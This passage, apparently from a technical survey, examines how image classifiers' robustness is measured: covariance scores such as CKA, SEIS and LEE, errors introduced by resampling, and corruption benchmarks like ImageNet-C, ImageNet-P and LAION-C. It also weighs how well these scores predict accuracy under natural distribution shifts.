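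They attribute the failure to a mathematical limit. They argue that, if a standard conjecture about computation holds, a network with a fixed number of layers can't multiply long sequences of three-dimensional rotations, and so can't have features that follow them exactly. This argument is weaker than the measurements, because the network receives only the final picture, after the rendering software has combined the rotations. A network that could work out the object's final orientation from that picture would have suitable features without multiplying any rotations.

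Fitting linear maps requires thousands of image pairs for each transformation, and it misses rules that aren't linear. Schlesinger and colleagues took an exactly covariant filter and added squared combinations of its outputs as extra features. No information was missing, but the best linear map still had a relative error of about 0.7.

They propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that requires no fitting. It measures how similar each pair of images is in the layer's features, does the same for the transformed images, and compares the two patterns of similarity. If T′ only rotates or reflects the feature space, CKA equals 1. The reverse doesn't hold, so a score of 1 can't prove covariance. CKA is also insensitive to aliasing. It did not reveal the damage when Schlesinger and colleagues kept only some of the pixels in a feature map, although a direct measure of covariance error rose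 by 62%. Blurring the map first removed most of that increase.

### Lost or re-encoded information

A large covariance error can mean that a layer has discarded information about the image's geometry, or that it has kept the information in a different form. Later layers can use re-encoded information but can't recover discarded information. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores to distinguish these cases.

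They start with a layer's responses to a batch of images and to transformed copies of them. For each set, they build a table with one row for each position in the feature map and one column for each channel of each image. (A channel is the map produced by one filter.) They discard minor variation, keeping 99% of the total. A standard technique called canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of weightings, wᵢ for the positions before the transformation and vᵢ for the positions after it, whose weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. If ρᵢ is the correlation for pair i and there are r pairs, the scores are

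S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ and S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

Suppose a shift moves the response to a bright spot from position 3 to position 4. A weighting that selects position 3 before the shift correlates perfectly with one that selects position 4 after it, so this pair adds 1 to the sum for S_equiv. The two weightings have no position in common, so their cosine is 0 and the pair adds nothing to S_inv. If the response had disappeared, it would add little to either score. The weightings in the published formula are in coordinates that may differ before and after the transformation, so a tester should convert both back to positions before computing the cosine.

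Lin and colleagues checked the S_equiv and S_inv scores by directly transforming the feature maps of a single layer. Both scores were close to 1 when the maps were unchanged and close to 0 with random data. When the maps were shifted, rotated or rescaled, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 but S_inv fell sharply.

They then applied small random warps to images and measured trained networks layer by layer. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, S_equiv fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, where S_inv was 0.14. In a vision transformer, S_equiv rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 and then fell to 0.47, while S_inv never exceeded about 0.06. Removing the transformer's position codes lowered its average S_equiv from 0.56 to 0.47. The transformer's scores cover only the patches, not the summary it uses for classification, so they don't conflict with Gruver and colleagues' finding that transformers'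 final outputs are about as stable as those of convolutional networks.

Training on warped images raised both scores. In the deepest layer of a smaller network, ResNet-18, S_equiv rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and S_inv from 0.28 to 0.41. The network became more tolerant of warps and kept more information about them.

A low S_equiv doesn't always mean that information is lost. SEIS compares positions but doesn't account for responses moving from one channel to another. When an image is rotated by 90 degrees, the response in a channel for vertical edges should move to the channel for horizontal edges. Schlesinger and colleagues tested SEIS on this kind of change in a network designed for covariance under rotation, and the score wrongly indicated that the information had been lost. The method also requires features arranged on a grid and detects only linear relationships.

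### Certificates for a range of warps

All these measurements miss the transformations between the ones tested. Geometric certificates cover a whole range of transformations, but only for one image at a time. The verifier starts with limits on the pixel values, like those in *Certified geometric robustness*, and computes limits for each layer of the network in turn, ending with a lower and an upper limit on each class's score. If "dog" scores at least 3.1 over the whole range and no other class can exceed 2.8, the label can't change anywhere in that range. If the limits overlap, the verifier can split the range in two and try again with tighter limits.

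The computation needed for verification grows quickly with the size of the network. Verifiers that always reach a definite answer are limited to small networks, according to *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, although splitting the problem into cases lets them handle larger ones. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that an earlier approach, which treated the warp as extra layers of the network, often gave limits too wide to be informative. The paper's own method gives tighter limits, and its certificates can cover several transformations applied at once to several objects in a scene.

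### Errors from the test itself

A tester who rotates a stored photograph has to calculate new pixel values, because the rotated grid doesn't line up with the old one. The usual method, bilinear resampling, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. Along one axis, a pixel with value x₀ and neighbours x₋₁ and x₁ becomes

x₀ + t(x₁ − x₋₁)/2 + |t|(x₁ − 2x₀ + x₋₁)/2

when the sampling point moves by a fraction t of a pixel. For a thin bright line with values 0, 1, 0, the centre becomes 1 − |t|. It gets darker whichever way the sampling point moves, so its brightness has a sharp peak at t = 0.

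*Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, November 2026) showed that, because of this peak, the response to a rotation and a shift together isn't the sum of the responses to each alone. Suppose a small rotation moves the sampling point 0.3 pixels to the right, and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left. Each alone lowers the bright pixel from 1 to 0.7, so the two effects added together would lower it to 0.4. But when both are applied, the movements cancel and the pixel stays at 1.

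Across a whole image, such errors may cancel or build up, depending on how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel. Bounja and Sakat derive a correction that accounts for the combined movement at every pixel. They use a linear formula to approximate how the changed pixels affect the classifier's margin, which is the gap between the scores of the leading class and a competitor. Halving the size of the transformation then cuts the prediction error to about a quarter with the correction, but may only halve it without.

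They tested whether this affects actual decisions on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet's classes. They applied 64 combinations of rotation and shift to each of 256 photographs and recorded whether a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, changed its label. In the main test, the scale was 0.4 pixels for both the shifts and the movement of the image's corners under rotation. The label still changed in 3,064 of 16,384 cases, or 18.7%. The network had been nearly undecided on half the photographs, so the rate for ordinary photographs would probably be lower.

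The task was to predict these changes without running the network on the final transformed images:

| Method of prediction | Wrong predictions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Add the separate effects of rotation and shifts | 11.97% | 0.137 s |
| Include the joint correction | 10.23% | 0.137 s |
| Directional finite differences | 10.00% | 0.274 s |

The joint correction reduced the error by 1.74 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 2.61. It gave 325 fewer false alarms but missed 40 more real changes. Directional finite differences avoid the theory by running the network on a very small version of each combined transformation and extrapolating. They were slightly more accurate than the joint correction but took twice as long to set up. Both methods still made many errors, because a classifier's response isn't linear even over a fraction of a pixel.

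The correction also helped find harmful transformations. On 512 small photographs from CIFAR-10, Bounja and Sakat used each formula to choose the rotation and shift most likely to change the label. The transformations chosen with the joint formula changed 51 labels, compared with 41 for those chosen by adding the separate effects.

Part of a measured covariance error can therefore come from the test's own resampling. Bilinear resampling blurs an image as well as moving it, and a classifier may react to the blur. LEE is also affected, because Gruver and colleagues transformed their images by bilinear interpolation and differentiated at t = 0, where a pixel can have two different slopes but an ordinary derivative gives only one. Bounja and Sakat found that the effect largely disappeared with bicubic resampling, which uses more neighbouring pixels and has no such peak. Repeating a test with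 both methods is a simple way to see how much the result depends on resampling.

Schlesinger and colleagues measured resampling error without a network, by comparing the raw pixels of handwritten digits before and after rotation. Quarter turns gave no error because they only rearrange the pixels. At other angles, 1 − CKA was about 0.0001, and a network designed for those rotations had about three times that. The larger errors in their main comparison, between 0.04 and 0.51, were far too big for resampling to explain. But CKA is so insensitive to interpolation that the direct covariance error at the same angles was a hundred to a thousand times larger. A tester using another measure has to estimate the resampling error in that measure's units.

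Resampling blurs a transformed image. The blur covers a smaller part of each final pixel if the photograph starts with more pixels than the network needs and is reduced to the network's input size after the transformation. Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns avoid resampling, but they leave out the fractional movements that reveal much of the aliasing.

Combined transformations need their own test. If small rotations change 2% of labels and small shifts change 2%, the two together could change far more than 4%, because the tester measured the shifts only on upright images. Rotating an image and then shifting it would also resample it twice, whereas a camera that tilts as it moves records the scene once. The tester should therefore calculate where the combined transformation moves each point, resample the image once, and count the changed labels over random combinations of angle and shift.

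## What does a corruption benchmark score establish?

Unlike a covariance measurement, a corruption benchmark score directly estimates accuracy, but only under the distortions the benchmark includes. It is weaker evidence about accuracy under other distortions, and much of the research since 2019 has tried to find out how much weaker.

### ImageNet-C and its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 distortions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

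- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The benchmark applies 15 distortions at five strengths each, which gives 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these distortions and supply four others, such as speckle noise and spattered mud, for tuning a model before the test.

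To summarise the results, they compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(c, s) is the share of images a model gets wrong under distortion c at strength s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [E_AlexNet(c, 1) + … + E_AlexNet(c, 5)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. A model with an mCE of 100% does about as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest distortions from dominating the average. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, for example, but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness.

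Two models can get the same score from opposite strengths. Here are two invented models on a benchmark with just those two distortions:

| | Error, noise | Error, brightness | CE, noise | CE, brightness | Mean CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35.4% | 45.2% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 70.9% | 22.6% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Model A would suit a camera that works at dusk, when sensors are noisy, and model B one that works in changing daylight. Their overall accuracy also differs, with A labelling 59.7% of the distorted images correctly and B 53.3%, because a percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much in the score as a point on noise. A buyer should therefore look at the 15 separate figures as well as the average.

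Whether a model counts as robust can also depend on the formula. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which compares how much accuracy each model loses, and on this measure ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses about 47 percentage points and AlexNet loses 45. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed between the two models. However, AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. It keeps only about 20% of its original accuracy under this noise, while ResNet-50 keeps about 38%, so ResNet-50 is more robust when measured by the share of accuracy kept.

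A model's score also depends on the reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to vision-language models, with a new reference model for each set of questions. On MMBench, where the reference model answers 85.3% of the undistorted questions correctly, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored between 56% and 71%, depending on the type of distortion. On the harder MMMU-Pro, where the reference model answers only 31.2% correctly, all models scored between 85% and 102%. The paper suggests that differences in robustness shrink on difficult reasoning tasks. But the scores are also closer together partly because the mCE divides by the reference model's error rate, which is higher on MMMU-Pro. At the references' undistorted error rates, avoiding five more errors per hundred questions would lower a model's score by 34 points on MMBench but by only 7 on MMMU-Pro.

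### ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, that tests stability and needs no correct labels. They turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. Four of the ten kinds of sequence apply a geometric change, shifting the photograph one pixel at a time, rotating it, tilting it or resizing it. The other six involve noise, blur, snow or brightness.

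The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames to which the classifier gives different labels, except that noisy frames are compared with the clean first frame. Dividing it by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over the ten kinds of perturbation gives the mean flip rate. Because the flip probability measures disagreement under small changes, the geometric half of ImageNet-P is a test of invariance that grew out of the benchmark tradition. ResNet-18 changed its label in 15.6% of the steps in the rescaling sequences, an average of nearly five changes in 30 steps.

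Flip probability compares only consecutive frames, so it can miss how long a change lasts. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" for the first 15 frames and "wolf" for the next 16. Its flip rate is 3.3% (one flip in 30 steps), but it contradicts its first answer on more than half of the frames. When applied to a flip probability, the accuracy bound limits the change in accuracy over a single step, not over the whole sequence.

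Stability and accuracy on corrupted images can rank two models differently. VGG-19, another convolutional network, was more stable than ResNet-18, with a mean flip rate of 66.9% against 72.8%, and was also more accurate on ordinary photographs. But ResNet-18 did better on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 84.7% against 88.9%.

### Which strengths count

The benchmark defines five levels of strength for each corruption, but researchers often use fewer. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses only the strongest level of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version, to save computation. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the strongest level of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hides the object. If people can't tell what an image shows, a model's error on it is hardly a failure of robustness.

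Published scores for the same type of corruption can differ widely. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, correctly classified 44.1% of images with shot noise, while *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 14.4%. Differences in noise strength or CLIP version could explain the gap. Scores are useful for ranking models only if all the models were evaluated on the same test.

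Even testing at all five ImageNet-C severity levels leaves gaps in the range of distortion. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much visual information each distorted image had lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). For the nine ImageNet-C distortions they examined, the five levels covered between 33% and 59% of this scale, depending on the distortion. Almost all the images with Gaussian noise lay in the upper half, so the benchmark contains very little mild Gaussian noise.

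When Shen and colleagues sampled strengths across the scale instead, some comparisons changed. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had nearly tied under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, but one was more accurate over the wider range. Two other networks swapped ranks. Tests of rescaling have a similar problem, since results at the tested sizes may not hold for sizes between them. Sampling strengths or sizes at random partly solves this. The scale works only for distortions that alter pixel values in place, so Shen and colleagues could not use it for geometric changes.

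### Training that resembles the test

Developers have improved ImageNet-C scores mainly through augmentation. They leave the 15 test distortions out of training, but other augmentations can produce similar images. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an image much like one with motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) investigated how much of the improvement comes from such resemblance.

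They first needed a way to measure it. For an image operation t, they computed

F(t) = average over images of h(t(x)) − h(x),

where h(x) is the last hidden layer of a trained network. F(t) describes how the operation typically changes the network's response. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a test distortion is then the distance from the distortion's average F to the nearest F among 100,000 random samples from the scheme. Mintun and colleagues used the nearest sample because a network needs few relevant examples. In a trial that mixed two distortions in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

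They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of 512 augmentation schemes, one for every possible subset of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. For 12 of the 15 distortions, schemes closer to the distortion tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on distortions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new distortions and kept the ten that were least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would find the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as the old one. They then tested published augmentation methods, including these:

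| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

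On ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost most of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, kept more than half. So part of the improvement on ImageNet-C was general and part was specific to its list of corruptions, in proportions that couldn't be determined from the original score. Five other models, whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, showed no consistent loss on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is unlikely that the new set is simply harder.

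Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that the new list has the same weakness as the old one. Without two of its ten distortions, the errors of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues compare robustness to a second learning problem, in which augmentations are the training examples and distortions are the test examples. ImageNet-C has millions of images, so it measures accuracy under each distortion very precisely, but it includes only 15 of the possible distortions.

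### Distortions that overlap and distortions left out

The effective sample is smaller still, because some of the 15 distortions test nearly the same ability. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks on one kind of noise and tested them on others. A network with ordinary training kept 79% of its accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, while one trained on speckle noise kept 96%, although its training included no salt-and-pepper noise.

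The same researchers later defined an overlap score, in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). They train one network on images with distortion 1, a second on images with distortion 2, and a third on clean images only. For each network and distortion, R is the accuracy on distorted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is the average of two ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

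- the first network's gain in R on distortion 2, divided by the second network's gain on it;
- the second network's gain in R on distortion 1, divided by the first network's gain on it.

All gains are relative to the network trained on clean images. Suppose that network has R = 0.5 on both distortions, and the networks trained on distortion 1 and distortion 2 each reach 0.9 on their own distortion. If the network trained on distortion 1 reaches 0.8 on distortion 2, and the network trained on distortion 2 reaches 0.7 on distortion 1, the ratios are 0.3/0.4 and 0.2/0.4, and the overlap is their mean, 0.625.

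Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably, as expected, since they all damage fine texture. The three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur and pixelation make up eight of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C, so a developer can greatly improve the average by solving what is largely one problem. ANT, a network trained on noise that an adversary had learned to make harmful, had a corruption error 21 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 on these eight distortions but only 5 points lower on the other seven.

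Laugros and colleagues also found two simple distortions that overlapped with none of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. One paints a plain border around the image, and the other covers part of it with a plain square. Three of the four networks known for good ImageNet-C results did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. With the square, DeepAugment's corruption error was 72%, against 63% for ResNet-50. A high rank on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't imply even average performance when part of the image is covered. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general danger that developers improve a chosen metric at the expense of the wider requirement behind it.

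ImageNet-C also omits rotations and shifts, as noted in the 2019 paper, although ImageNet-P includes them. These are among the changes that covariance checks are best suited to. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises corruption benchmarks for grouping distortions by design convenience rather than by how they arise when a camera forms an image. Organising the list by cause would at least make such omissions easier to notice.

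### Web-scale training and LAION-C

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer models learn from billions of web images, including plenty that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the old distortions are no longer new to these models. They easily found images with similar distortions in LAION, a large public collection of web images.

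*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* reports results that support this argument. It compares CLIP with SynCLIP, a counterpart trained on generated images, which seldom contain such flaws. Shot noise reduced CLIP's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.1% and SynCLIP's from 55.1% to 19.9%. Generated images differ from real ones in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing noise in training.

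Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts segments of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
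- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker.

They applied these at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", and tested 58 models. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the scores of the stronger models had levelled off near the top. On LAION-C they remained widely spread:

| Observer | Accuracy on LAION-C |
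|---|---|
| EVA (the best model) | 67.5% |
| Best human participant | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human participant | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The human figures come from 19 people who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have since been replaced by newer models. To check that the distorted images still held enough information, the researchers trained one of the models on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so most of its earlier errors on these two distortions were not caused by missing information.

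The best models' results suggest that they have improved at handling unfamiliar distortions and haven't just seen the old ones in training. But a model can label an image correctly without recognising the object. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that when stickers hide nearly all of an object, models use what remains of the background, such as the water around a boat. A model that does this could fail on a boat in a car park.

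The new benchmark also changes the ranking of models less than one might expect. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the full ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that they ranked 83% of model pairs in the same order. Even among strong models, ImageNet-C scores therefore helped predict performance on quite different distortions.

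ImageNet-C is also still hard for some current models. In the 2026 paper on prototype-based adaptation, CLIP's accuracy averaged 25.7% over the 15 distortions, ranging from 13.0% with Gaussian noise to 55.0% with altered brightness. A method that adjusts the model during testing raised the average only to 26.3%.

LAION-C's designers accepted very artificial distortions to find ones absent from billions of web images. One distortion, for example, rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera does. A LAION-C score is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar distortions in general than about any particular condition a deployed camera will encounter.

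### From artificial distortions to natural shifts

Developers mostly want to know how well a model will do on real images that differ from its training set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to such images.

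They argue that such a comparison must allow for ordinary accuracy, because better models tend to do better on every test. They define

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary accuracy.

The expected accuracy on a shifted set comes from a curve fitted to the results of models with standard training. If models that are 80% accurate on ordinary images typically reach 68% on the shifted set, a model that reaches 71% with the same 80% accuracy on ordinary images has an effective robustness of 3 points.

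Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, the newer set of test photographs, almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for models trained with extra data or with methods meant to improve robustness. The correlation was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Results were similar for the other natural shifts they tested. The fact that a model handles corruptions unusually well for its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that it handles new photographs unusually well.

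This result is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than it may seem, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals, and there is no strong reason why resistance to noise or fog should help with them. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix was 11.2 points more accurate than its accuracy on ordinary images predicted. That combination also did best on ImageNet-C in a comparison by Mintun and colleagues, who suggest that robustness carries over when the artificial and natural changes look alike. This would explain why studies reached conflicting conclusions.

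Some artificial distortions predict robustness to natural shifts between datasets better than others. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur were more closely related to these shifts than most distortions, though training on these two didn't make models substantially more robust to such shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also reports that certain selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. Benchmark designers could therefore choose distortions for their predictive value, but they would need real shifted images to measure it.

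The most favourable evidence comes from road scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that assign every pixel to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. It compared their performance on Cityscapes images artificially distorted at the middle strength with their performance on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

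| Artificial distortion | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial distortions are a reliable proxy on average, and that developers needn't collect images in bad weather to compare models. The averages support using such a test to rank models of varying quality. But the researchers didn't adjust for performance on clean images, so the correlation of 0.759 may largely reflect the models' general quality. It therefore doesn't contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found after making that adjustment. A correlation also doesn't measure how well any one model performs. Even if artificial snow ranked the models perfectly, a developer would still need images of real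 snow to learn how many pedestrians a given model misses in it.

Performance under artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than performance under artificial fog did, so a distortion's name is a poor guide to which real condition it represents.

### Correctness and renewal

Despite these limits, a corruption benchmark can detect a failure that no consistency test can. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a perfect flip rate of zero on ImageNet-P, but its mCE on ImageNet-C is about 129%, far worse than AlexNet's. The benchmark also covers noise, blur and weather, which follow no geometric rule.

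Researchers can also replace or extend the list of distortions when it becomes too familiar. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) evaluates its training method on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The 12 distortions in ImageNet-3DCC account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. The paper also applies the original 15 distortions to ImageNetV2, a different set of photographs, and uses corrupted datasets for finding and outlining objects. A method that improves results on all of these is less likely to owe its success to a resemblance between its training and one list of distortions.

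Renewing a benchmark works only while the new distortions stay out of training. Li, Klein and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but this is hard to enforce once the images are public and models learn from whatever is on the web. Mintun and colleagues propose a standard machine-learning safeguard, in which developers tune their methods on one set of distortions and report results on a deliberately dissimilar set. The four tuning distortions that come with ImageNet-C are poorly suited to this because they are too similar to the 15 test distortions.

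## Does measured covariance predict accuracy on new data?

More accurate classifiers usually respond more consistently to shifted or rotated images. This correlation makes consistency useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show that low covariance error on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The largest study compares covariance error with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Another large study uses distribution-shifted datasets, but it measures consistency on those same datasets, using a measure that also depends on the model's confidence.

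### Accurate models are more consistent

The broadest evidence comes from Gruver and colleagues' study of 410 classifiers. Across architectures, classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images tended to have lower local equivariance error (LEE) under shifts, and the correlation was strong. The trend also held for rotations and shears, and for two measures that used shifts of up to ten pixels.

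Larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced covariance error more than BlurPool, a design change intended to reduce it. BlurPool, a filter that removes high frequencies before a layer lowers the resolution, made a ResNet-50 more covariant, but by less. One of the better training methods relied heavily on Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Neither has an obvious connection to covariance, so low covariance error may be a sign of good training without being the reason for high accuracy.

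Part of the relationship is arithmetic. If a classifier labels both an image and its transformed copy correctly, the two labels agree. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so

D ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − A_T),

where D is the disagreement rate, and A and A_T are the accuracies on the original and transformed images. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both can change at most 20% of its labels, while one that is 60% accurate on both could change up to 80%. Very accurate models have little room to be inconsistent.

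Confidence may also contribute, because LEE uses probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the difference z between their scores changes the leading probability p by

dp/dt = p(1 − p) dz/dt.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 at p = 0.7 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same change in the scores produces a squared error about 450 times smaller for the more confident model. This effect can't explain the whole trend, because one of the measures with larger shifts counts changed labels.

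Covariance inside the network is less closely related to accuracy. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) compared each channel's response to a transformed image with the transformed responses of all channels to the original, and kept the best match. Across six ImageNet models, the match under shifts correlated somewhat with accuracy in the early and middle layers and almost perfectly just before the class probabilities. The match under rotations correlated little with accuracy before the layer that averages over all positions. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

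Bruintjes and colleagues also trained versions of one network with different numbers of channels. The versions with fewer channels were more covariant in their inner layers, but all versions were similarly covariant at the output. A tester who looked only at the inner layers could therefore prefer a smaller network for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

A more accurate network can be less invariant. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) trained four network designs to recognise maritime objects in overhead images, which have no natural upright orientation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet tended to be slightly more accurate than those trained from scratch, but their features were less invariant to rotation.

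### Effective invariance

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, examined accuracy on shifted datasets as well as ordinary ones. They proposed a score called effective invariance, or EI. If a classifier gives its chosen label a probability p on the original image and p_t on the transformed copy, then

EI = √(p · p_t) if the two labels agree, and EI = 0 otherwise.

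Two matching labels score 0.85 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, but only 0.24 if their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. A model's score is the average over all test images, and it can be computed without knowing the correct labels.

The transformations were rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which rearrange the pixels without resampling them. Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet models on eight test sets and averaged each model's scores over the three angles on each set. The test sets included the ordinary validation images, three versions of ImageNetV2, sketches, and the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

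In the main comparison, the correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.915 on every test set, and the rank correlation was above 0.875. Accuracy (A) was first converted to log(A/(1 − A)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Results were similar for 90 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10 and two newer datasets.

The relationship was less consistent on two very hard test sets, where 83 of the 150 models were less than 20% accurate. One was ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabels them, and the other was a heavily blurred version of the ordinary images. Linear correlations stayed above 0.88, but rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.86. Most models trained only on ImageNet were scattered at low accuracy, while those trained on more data formed a clearer line. EI therefore distinguished strong models from weak ones better than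 it ranked the weak ones.

### How much of the correlation is confidence?

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more conventional measure of invariance, did much worse. It compares the full set of class probabilities before and after a transformation and is zero when they are identical, so a good measure of this kind should correlate negatively with accuracy.

| Test set | Correlation with accuracy, Jensen–Shannon divergence | Correlation with accuracy, effective invariance |
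|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | −0.861 | 0.929 |
| Shifted set 1 | −0.173 | 0.928 |
| Shifted set 2 | 0.131 | 0.915 |
| Shifted set 3 | −0.297 | 0.910 |

On hard images, many classifiers spread their probability over many classes. Two nearly flat distributions are similar even if the model can't identify either image, so an unsure model scores well on the divergence but poorly on EI. In one of Deng and colleagues' illustrations, a confident pair of matching predictions has an EI of 0.630 and an unsure pair has 0.112, although the unsure pair counts as more invariant under the divergence.

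To find out what produces the correlation, it helps to write a model's average EI as a product:

average EI = (1 − D) × average of √(p · p_t) over the images whose labels agree.

Only the factor 1 − D measures whether the labels are stable. A developer can change the other factor without changing any label by multiplying the class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a two-class model gives every image and its rotated copy the same label with probability 0.73. Doubling the scores would raise that probability to 0.88 and increase the model's EI by the same amount, without changing its accuracy or disagreement rate.

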